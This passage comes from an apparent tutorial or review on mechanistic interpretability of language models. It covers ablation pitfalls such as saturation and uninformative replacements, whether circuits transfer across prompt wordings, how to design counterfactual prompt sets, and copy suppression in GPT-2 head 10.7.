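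### The measure has no room left to move

A probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so equal changes inside the model can look very unequal from outside. If only two answers are possible, the right one has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the logit difference. Suppose an ablation lowers d by 3 on two prompts.

| Logit difference before | After | Probability before | After | Fall in probability |
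|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.953 | about 0.05 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.119 | about 0.61 |

The component contributed equally to both answers, but its apparent effect is over thirteen times as large on the second prompt. The apparent effect is also small when the model already gets the prompt wrong. If d is −4, a further fall of 3 lowers the probability by less than 0.02. Components therefore look most important on prompts where the model is undecided.

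Accuracy is an even worse measure of the effect. After the ablation, the model still answers the first prompt in the table correctly but gets the second wrong, so the measured effect goes from zero to total.

The logit difference avoids this problem, but it can level off too. Ahmad and colleagues pushed their neurons well past the value they take on the opposite statement, to several times the normal difference between the two statements. The contributions of later parts of the model changed steadily within the natural range but flattened beyond it, even though they were measured as a logit difference. An ablation that forces a component to an extreme value can therefore give similar results on prompts where the component's normal contribution differs.

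A researcher can check for saturation by plotting the drop on each prompt against the model's score before the ablation. If probability falls only slightly on prompts where the model started out confident, while logit difference falls by about the same amount on all prompts, the variation comes from the probability scale. This check matters most for tasks such as greater-than, which researchers usually score with probabilities.

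### The replacement carries the same information

Some ablations replace a component's value on the tested prompt with its value from another prompt. If the two values are the same, the replacement changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero no matter how heavily the model relies on that component.

Suppose a head passes on whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and we replace its output on the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" with its output on another sentence from the same dataset. If that sentence is "The book on the shelf", the head now carries "singular" and the model may write "is". If it is "The books on the shelf", the head still carries "plural" and the model still writes "are". In a dataset with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a randomly drawn sentence matches the prompt in number half the time. If the drop is 2 when the subjects differ in number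 and 0 when they match, the average is 1, and the results look just like those of a head that acts on half of the prompts.

Partial overlap has the same effect, but weaker. In the greater-than task, replacing a start year of 1741 with 1738 barely changes which endings are valid, so a head that carries the year will seem to matter much less than it would if the replacement were 1701.

McGrath and colleagues found this kind of variation when they ablated each layer by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements brought the layer's direct effect close to zero, but individual replacements had substantially different effects, and they concluded that the method needs a reasonably large sample. They also warn that output from a badly chosen prompt can still promote the original answer.

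Ahmad and colleagues put a number on how much of the signal a replacement removes. Let m be the midpoint between the component's values on a prompt and on its matching opposite, and let Δ be the second value minus the first. A replacement v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its value on the opposite prompt. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on one prompt and 1 on its opposite. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −1.5. If the values on another pair are 3.5 and 2.5, zero ablation gives a dose of −6. Both ablations set the neuron to zero, but the second overshoots the opposite value by far more relative to the difference between the pair's values. Mean ablation and random replacements also give every pair a different dose. A replacement is uninformative if its dose is close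 to +1.

Ablation may also show a large effect for a head that does nothing on the tested prompt, if the replacement comes from a prompt where the head was active. The ablation then inserts a false signal. Li and Janson call this "spoofing".

Changing the replacement while keeping the prompt fixed tests whether the result depends on the replacement. If the first replacement causes no drop and the second causes a large one, either the first was uninformative or the second was misleading. The head's direct effect on the unmodified run helps to decide which. Comparing the saved output with the original before running the ablation also helps, because if the two are nearly identical, the ablation will show no effect.

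### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a head adds 1.2 to the logit difference whenever it is active, but ablating it seems to do nothing on a prompt where that difference is 6 before ablation. The invented numbers below show what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only one that applied. The probabilities again assume two possible answers.

| Explanation | Direct effect before ablation | Direct effect after ablation | Drop in logit difference | Drop in probability |
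|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later components compensate | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| The measure is saturated | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| The replacement is uninformative | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The probability alone gives almost the same result in every row. The logit difference distinguishes saturation from the other cases, and the two direct effects distinguish those cases from each other. All of these numbers come from runs the researcher has to make anyway.

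Several of these causes often act together in real prompts. In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, heads responded to particular triggers, backup components may have compensated for the ablated ones, and the measure was a probability. It makes sense to address the measurement first, by switching to the logit difference and trying a second replacement for the ablated activation, because both take little work. Any variation that remains is more likely to come from the model.

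Direct effects are a good guide only for components that write straight to the output, as the name movers do. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large effects when ablated but almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers. An early head can therefore have a direct effect near zero even when its trigger is present. The researcher has to compare the head's attention and output across prompts instead, and hold different later components fixed to see which ones respond.

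## Whether one task uses the same components under every wording

An attention head may do nothing on a prompt because the model uses other components to answer it. If the components used depend on the wording, an ablation result from one template won't hold for the whole task. Some studies found that two templates of one task had circuits with almost no edges in common, while others found that the model used the same heads on nearly every example. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because some studies compared heads, while others compared edges, neurons or the information that passes between heads.

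### Templates with separate circuits

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. They scored edges with a refinement of EAP-IG and made every circuit the same size, large enough that faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits.

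The circuits formed two groups, each corresponding to a set of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, and in both models on the IOI task.

The agreement templates, however, differ in grammar as well as wording. They consist of 15 sentence frames, each with a singular and a plural version. In nine of them, such as "The key next to the cabinets", the noun that decides the verb comes early, so the model has to carry its number to the end of the prompt. In the other six, such as "The keys that the guard", the prompt ends on the deciding noun, so its number is already at the final position and heads that move information between positions may not be needed. This difference could produce two separate groups even if the model used the same components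 for true paraphrases. The IOI templates are closer to paraphrases, so they are better evidence that wording matters.

The difference can affect attempts to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit they had found on one prompt to try to push the model towards plural verbs on another, but the model moved towards singular verbs.

They also tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to use the same circuit for every template. They used code models whose training had forced many weights to zero. The tasks were to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates of a task overlapped much more.

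But circuits for the two tasks also overlapped more, reaching about the same level of overlap as circuits for different templates of the quotation task. A sparser model has fewer parts available, so each part may serve more purposes. The increase in overlap therefore doesn't show that the model had merged its template circuits into one.

### The same head with different inputs

Two circuits can also contain the same head but give it different information. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied this with a method called ACC++, which traces why a head attends where it does. Before normalisation, the score for attention from position d to position s is

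score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions. The head attends more strongly when x_d has a large component along one direction and x_s has a large component along its partner. The method then works as follows.

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions between which it attends strongly.
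2. Split the residual stream at one of those positions into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a possible signal to the head.
4. Rank the signals by their estimated contribution to the attention, and remove them from the top down until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones the head needed.
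5. Repeat the procedure for the attention heads that sent those signals.

ACC++ starts from the components that write directly to the answer and traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model, without a counterfactual prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 components and 154 edges. ACC++ explains only attention, so it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. Its threshold is also a rule of thumb.

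Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct answer is the first name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and the second in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A set of prompts that varies only the name order would therefore capture the main difference in GPT-2 small but miss much of the variation in Pythia-160M.

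Head 9.9, the name mover from the worked example, appears in both of the GPT-2 groups. But the signals that reach it at the end of the sentence differ so much between the two name orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 then attends to the marked name. This signal can't identify the right name when it comes first. In that case, the labels described vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure.

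A language model wrote and judged these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' statistical test for having a meaningful description. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on the labels. Ablating the output of head 9.9 could lower the logit difference under both name orders, which would make the mechanism look the same. A researcher would have to ablate the edges into the head to detect the difference.

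Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The model reused its components across languages, but some of the signals between components were specific to one language. Circuits clustered by template first and then by language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (the correlation between grammatical distance and circuit distance was 0.83), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

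### Testing a circuit on another wording

Overlap measures how many parts two circuits share, but not whether the unshared parts matter. A more direct test is to measure how faithful the circuit from one wording is on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for IOI, entity binding, addition and the continuation of repeated sequences. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model couldn't do reasonably well.

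They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the sentence structure, and others changed the number of items to track or the kind of name. One IOI variant ends in "John was given a drink by", and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges and tested the resulting circuit on 200 new prompts.

Let f(C, D) be the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. The shortfall when a circuit moves from variant i to variant j is

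shortfall = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

If the circuit found on variant j scores 0.88 on that variant and the circuit found on variant i scores 0.60 on it, the shortfall is 0.28. Rai and colleagues counted a shortfall as a failure to transfer only if it exceeded the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting a pair once for each model.

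| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence continuation | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Results also differ a lot between tasks. Circuits for sequence continuation transferred every time, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways.

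Failure in both directions is the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, and it occurred in only seven pairs. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. One variant might need everything the other needs plus an extra step, in which case its circuit would work on both variants, while the simpler circuit would fail on the harder variant because it lacks that step. The two variants could also use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues consider both explanations possible, so the 86 one-way results can't all be counted as changes of mechanism.

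Some variants are also much harder for the model. GPT-2 small got about 99% of standard IOI prompts right, but only 60.8% when the prompt had three people and 68.4% when it had an extra sentence about the indirect object. If the full model's score barely differs between the original and counterfactual prompts, the denominator of the faithfulness score is small, and a modest difference between circuits can look like a large failure.

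In the clearest example of poor transfer, the wording barely changed. Rai and colleagues listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked what one box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Many researchers would treat these prompts as one template with a slot for the box name. Faithfulness can therefore differ greatly within a single template if the position of the answer varies.

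Transfer weakened gradually as the positions moved further apart. Edge overlap also fell, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last. This looks more like a mixture of mechanisms whose balance shifts with position than a sudden switch from one mechanism to another. It would also fit with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding of three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where earlier researchers had described one circuit.

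### Evidence for shared components

#### Heads and MLP blocks recur

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often the same components recur across examples of a task. They studied five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. They then calculated the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples.

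With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. With RelP, a second attribution method, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

Requiring a component to appear in only half of the examples is lenient. With EAP-IG, the mean share for heads and MLP blocks was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of the examples, and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. The study compared different examples of a task rather than deliberate rewordings, so its evidence about wording is only indirect.

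MLP blocks account for much of the reuse in some models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit containing a tenth of the components has about 23. Any two circuits made up of 23 MLP blocks would share at least 20 of them. With EAP-IG, the task circuits in the two Gemma models were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. High reuse in these models may therefore only show that nearly every MLP block has a large effect on nearly every prompt.

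#### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts whose wording differs much more. An instruction prompt describes the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is". An example prompt only illustrates it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The researchers converted the output of attention heads directly into words and looked for heads whose words described the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words such as "cities" on both kinds of capital-city prompt.

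They call these lexical task heads. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of the heads for a task appeared under both kinds of prompt. But the definition is loose, because a head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches a word on the task's list on at least 10% of the prompts. A head could therefore count as shared even if it produced no such word on most prompts of either kind.

A patching experiment gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over instruction prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered wrongly. They did the same with outputs from example prompts. Both sets of outputs increased accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. Patching restored about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The heads therefore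 seem to carry a similar signal under both kinds of prompt.

That signal was stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly, where more of the shared heads were active and their outputs were larger. Strengthening the heads' outputs also corrected some of the wrong answers. Ablating a shared head could therefore have a large effect under one wording and a small effect under another, even though the head has the same function in both.

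In earlier work, however, Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples produced function vectors through mostly different heads. Function vectors are internal signals that trigger a task without describing it in words. Whether two kinds of prompt share heads can therefore depend on which step of the task the researcher examines.

#### The IOI circuit with an extra sentence

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the IOI sentence by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names appear twice. If GPT-2 small relied only on repetition to identify the name to avoid, it would have no way to choose, but it still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

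The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' original circuit on 200 such prompts and on 200 more in which the correct name appeared three times. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
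| Right name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ablation made the circuit seem to generalise better than the full model. The standard circuit has paths from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the second "Mary". When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, they removed the evidence that "Mary" also repeats. The remaining heads could rule out only "John", so they favoured the right answer. In the full model, some of these heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

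Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits contained all 110 original edges, plus 10 more when the right name appeared twice and 20 more when it appeared three times. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% and 85%, respectively. The new circuits reproduced about 77% of the full model's logit difference, so other components may also play a part.

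This result also exposes a weakness in the transfer test. On the prompts where the right name appears twice, the original circuit scored 1.29 and the new one scored 0.77. By the rule of Rai and colleagues, the shortfall would be 0.77 − 1.29 = −0.52, which counts as successful transfer. But the original circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour, so it is a poor fit. The test should therefore also count scores far above 1 as failures.

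### Are only the larger parts shared?

A model may reuse the same heads and MLP blocks under different wordings while the edges, neurons and signals change, which would reconcile these findings. Head 9.9 fits this explanation because it appears in both groups of IOI circuits but receives different signals. The overlap measurements only partly support this explanation.

| Components compared | Prompts compared | Amount shared | Source |
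|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Standard IOI and IOI with the right name repeated | 26 of 26 | Nainani and colleagues |
| Lexical task heads | Instructions and examples | 73% on average | Yang and colleagues |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Examples of one task | 88.6% (median) | Li and Subramani |
| Edges | Standard IOI and IOI with the right name repeated | 85% to 92% | Nainani and colleagues |
| Edges | Variants of one task | Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.55 (medians) | Rai and colleagues |
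| Edges | Agreement templates from different groups | Almost none | Wu and colleagues |
| Neurons | Examples of one task | 3.9% (median) | Li and Subramani |

The studies calculated these amounts in different ways, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, edges can change with the wording but don't always, since the edge results range from almost no overlap to more than 90%.

The high figures for larger components are also less informative than they look, because two wordings can share an MLP block without sharing any of the computation inside it. Each MLP block in the models Li and Subramani studied contains more than 8,000 neurons. If one example relies on a thousand of them and another relies on a different thousand, both circuits still include the whole block.

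Larger components also recur across different tasks. Li and Subramani compared heads and MLP blocks and found that the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Two wordings that share half of their heads and blocks may therefore have no more in common than two unrelated tasks. Overlap between wordings is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is clearly higher than the overlap between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of attribution method can change the circuit more than the choice of task.

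Despite the low figure for neurons, a small group does recur. A tenth of the neurons in these models is roughly 23,000 to 35,000, and 3.9% of that is about 900 to 1,400. Ablating the recurring neurons generally did more damage than ablating an equal number of random ones, although not for IOI. Some tasks therefore seem to rely on a small set of shared neurons and many others that vary from example to example.

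Edge overlap is also a poor predictor of whether a circuit will work on another variant. In the experiment by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way.

The proposed reconciliation describes some of the results, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism is the same. The measured overlap depends heavily on component size, and a shared component can function differently under different wordings.

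### Several circuits can perform one task

A search can find very different circuits for identical prompts, so low overlap doesn't prove that two wordings use different mechanisms either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed this for IOI in GPT-2 small. They searched for a small set of edges that could perform the task with every other edge set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

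The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On other tasks, pairs of successful circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

The penalty exaggerates the difference, but it isn't the only cause. Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only the random starting point. The IOI circuits had 987 edges on average, and just 20 edges appeared in all of them. ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time, also found different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads in each layer.

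As a simplified example, suppose ten edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes the test if its total is at least 4. Any four edges will pass, which gives 210 possible four-edge circuits, and many pairs of these share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that edge contributions add up approximately linearly.

#### How much freedom is there?

Their test is lenient, since a circuit passes on a prompt whenever it makes the right name more likely than the wrong one, by any margin. When they used another search method and required only the right answer, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.064. It rose to 0.34 when they required the circuits to match the full model's probabilities for all words. A stricter standard of faithfulness therefore leaves fewer possible circuits, but still more than one.

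Chen and colleagues believe that these alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because a search over thousands of edges can find a set that works in isolation even if the full model doesn't rely on it.

Circuits that overlap very little can also share an important part. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 11 edges that all of their penalised IOI circuits shared, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. With only three of these edges, which form a path through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, it did so 86.7% of the time.

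Removing any one of the three edges from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is some evidence against the idea that the task is spread over many interchangeable edges.

Searches that could not use any of the three edges failed to find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. But when Chen and colleagues separated the prompts by name order, they found small circuits that worked well on each half without those edges. A component can therefore seem essential to a task because it serves several kinds of prompt at once, even though the model has an alternative for each kind.

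#### What transfer tests can settle

Suppose circuits A and B both work on two templates, but a search finds A on one template and B on the other. The circuits could have almost no overlap, which would wrongly suggest that the templates use different mechanisms. A transfer test, which runs each circuit on the other template, would reveal the mistake because both circuits would still work. The nearly separate circuits reported by Wu and colleagues would be stronger evidence of different mechanisms if they also failed this test.

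Random variation in the search is unlikely to explain those circuits. The method that found them doesn't start from a random point, and circuits from the same group of templates overlapped substantially. The circuits of Franco and colleagues also varied systematically with name order or wording. But a method could consistently select one of several workable circuits for each template, so the clusters don't prove that the model has no common circuit.

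Failure to transfer is better evidence, because it shows that one variant's circuit lacks something the other variant needs. But a third circuit might still work on both. Rai and colleagues tested one circuit per variant. They also found that a search on a mixture of two different tasks can return a single circuit faithful to both, so a circuit that works on both variants may just combine two mechanisms.

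Repeating the search would strengthen the evidence. A researcher could find several circuits for each variant, using different prompts or random starting points, and test them all on both variants. If circuits from the same variant work on each other's prompts but every circuit from the other variant fails on them, the failure is probably not an accident of the search. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the natural place to start.

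## Building a varied set of prompts

A circuit found on one template may fail on another, so a claim about a task needs prompts that differ in all the ways the task allows. Even a large set of prompts can lack this variety. Wang and colleagues generated IOI prompts from only 15 templates, with two name orders and 100 first names. These allow 297,000 prompts before counting places and objects, but every template introduces the two people with "and" between their names.

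### State the population

Before writing any prompts, the researcher should define the population, which is the set of prompts that the claim covers. "IOI sentences" is too vague a definition. In the variant from Rai and colleagues that ends in "John was given a drink by", the right answer is still "Mary", but Mary now gives the drink instead of receiving it. This sentence belongs in the population if the claim is that the model picks the name that appears only once, but not if the claim is about indirect objects.

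A usable definition of IOI might cover English text that introduces two people by first name, mentions one of them again, and stops just before the name of the person who receives an object or a remark. The recipient's name must have appeared only once, because GPT-2 small does much worse at the task when both names repeat.

### Decide what varies

Next, the researcher lists every feature of the prompt that can vary without changing the task. For most tasks, these include the sentence template, the words that fill its slots, the order of the names, the length of the text, the position of the relevant item, the topic and the language. If a feature is the same in every prompt, the results support a claim only about prompts that share it.

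A feature that varies together with the answer can make an ablation result misleading. If every prompt names the recipient first, a head that always copies the first name would look like a head that identifies recipients. If the recipient came second in half of the prompts, the copying head would be wrong on that half.

The simplest remedy is to cross the features, which means using every combination of their values. Crossing name order with the choice of recipient gives four prompts for each pair of names:

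| Prompt | Right name | Position of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | first |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | second |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John | first |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John | second |

Each name is now the answer equally often in each position. Using every combination of features would soon produce too many prompts, so the researcher can choose places and objects at random, as long as all four versions of a sentence use the same place and object.

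Changing one feature can accidentally change another. A researcher who wants longer IOI prompts might insert a sentence between the two clauses. When Wang and colleagues inserted one about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence named the giver instead, the figure was 0.4%. The errors therefore came from repeating the recipient's name, not from the extra length. The extra sentence that Rai and colleagues used also names the recipient, so the low accuracy on that variant isn't evidence that GPT-2 small is less accurate on longer prompts. A sentence without names, such as "It was raining that day", would be a better test of length.

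### Set whole templates aside

Before running any ablations, the researcher should reserve some templates for testing the finding later. A random split of the prompts would put every template in both parts, so the test would cover only new combinations of words.

Near copies cause the same problem. Two of the templates Wang and colleagues used differ only in whether "afterwards" starts a new sentence. Two others differ only in whether they refer to the object being given as "it" or repeat its name. Templates this similar should go on the same side of the split.

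### Decide what to do with wrong answers

If a researcher keeps only the prompts that the model gets right, the claim covers only those prompts.

Dropping the prompts a model gets wrong also changes the mix of prompts, because the hardest variants lose the most. Suppose a set contains 200 prompts from each of five IOI variants that Rai and colleagues tested: the two name orders, the passive, the extra sentence and three people. GPT-2 small's accuracy on these ranges from 99.6% when the giver comes first to 60.8% with three people. About 845 of the 1,000 prompts would remain, and the share of prompts with three people would fall from 20% to 14%.

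Dropping the prompts the model got wrong can also change the measured effects. Suppose that on the three-person prompts, ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1.0 when the model was right and raises it by 0.5 when the model was wrong. The average drop is 0.41 over all these prompts, but 1.0 over the ones the model got right, and that second average hides the fact that the head lowers the logit difference on the prompts the model got wrong.

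It is usually better to keep all the prompts, report accuracy for each template, and report results separately for the prompts the model answers correctly. If the claim is about correct answers, it is reasonable to drop the prompts the model gets wrong, but the researcher should choose the exclusion rule before seeing any ablation results and apply it to the reserved templates too.

### Build the counterfactual pairs

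A prompt and its counterfactual should differ only in the information under study. Wang and colleagues showed how much the choice of counterfactual matters by testing four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. These heads carry two signals: which name to avoid and where that name first appeared. The researchers replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from different kinds of counterfactual. The table shows each kind applied to the apple sentence, with the average logit difference over many prompts.

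| Source of the replacement | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

Across all six combinations they tested, the logit difference was roughly

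2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The counterfactual in the last row is the one from the worked example with head 9.9. It is good for finding heads that affect the answer, but it reverses both signals at once and so can't separate them.

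The choice of counterfactual also affects which heads a search finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the giver, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost all of their methods found all three. They recommend trying changes to different words.

The counterfactual has to change the relevant information everywhere it appears. One task in the study by Rai and colleagues repeats a list of names and stops partway through the last repetition. Changing a name only in the last repetition would leave the pattern visible in the earlier ones, so they changed it in every repetition.

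#### Keep the tokens aligned

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with each word in the same position, because an ablation usually copies a component's output from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. If a one-token name becomes a two-token name, every later word shifts by one position, and the output saved at "gave" is copied to "a" or "an". The ablation then disrupts the sentence as well as changing the name. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only names, places and objects that are one token long. The researcher should check token counts with the model's tokenizer, since even a short word can be two tokens.

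#### Prefer natural words to noise

Some researchers remove the information in the key words by adding random noise to the vectors that represent them, instead of writing a second, matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with natural alternatives and found that noise could disrupt the model in other ways.

On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a natural replacement that reversed the roles of the two names, they favoured the other name just as strongly. Noise split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. It also made head 0.10 look harmful, although that head normally helps by detecting the repeated name.

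The difference was also large when Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city a landmark is in. When they restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with natural replacements. They tentatively attribute this to noise producing internal states that never occur in normal use, but they don't claim that results from noise are wrong. They recommend natural replacements unless no comparable word has the right number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda later added that the amount of noise matters a lot, because with slightly less of it the model may still give the right answer, which leaves no damage to explain.

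*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts in language models, assigns fixed counterfactual prompts to every prompt in its training, validation and test sets. Some keep the right answer and others change it, for example by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the same fixed pairs. Fixed pairs make methods comparable, but a researcher still has to try a second kind of counterfactual to learn whether a result depends on the pairing.

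### Compare templates with ordinary text

Templates only vary what the researcher thought of varying. This can lead to a wrong description, as with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. On IOI prompts, the head lowers the logit of the correct name, so Wang and colleagues called it a "negative name mover". They speculated that it makes the model less confident, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

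McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and examined a sample from the 5% of completions where this had the greatest effect. Those completions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the head was doing what they call copy suppression, which has three steps:

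1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

The head does the same thing on IOI prompts. The name movers copy "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. But in IOI the copied word is always the right answer, so copy suppression always looks harmful. Testing more names, name orders and IOI templates would only have made the original description look more certain. In ordinary text the copied word is often wrong, and the head improves the model's predictions overall.

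McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They removed everything the head adds directly to the output except copy suppression, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The share explained is

1 − D_kept/D_removed,

where D_kept is the average change when copy suppression remains and D_removed is the average change when they ablate the whole direct effect. The result was 76.9%. If removing the whole direct effect changed the output by 0.10, for example, keeping copy suppression would reduce the change to about 0.023. Almost a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

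#### One source of text can mislead too

Ordinary text can still lack variety. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

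The neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, so anyone who used only one dataset would have found a clear but misleading pattern. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron to represent the concept those sentences share.

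Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's internal space. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the most extreme sentences from one dataset tend to resemble each other. The results show that a description of a neuron based on one dataset can fail on another. However, the researchers measured activations, not ablation effects, so they didn't show that ablating neuron 221 would affect questions and novels differently.

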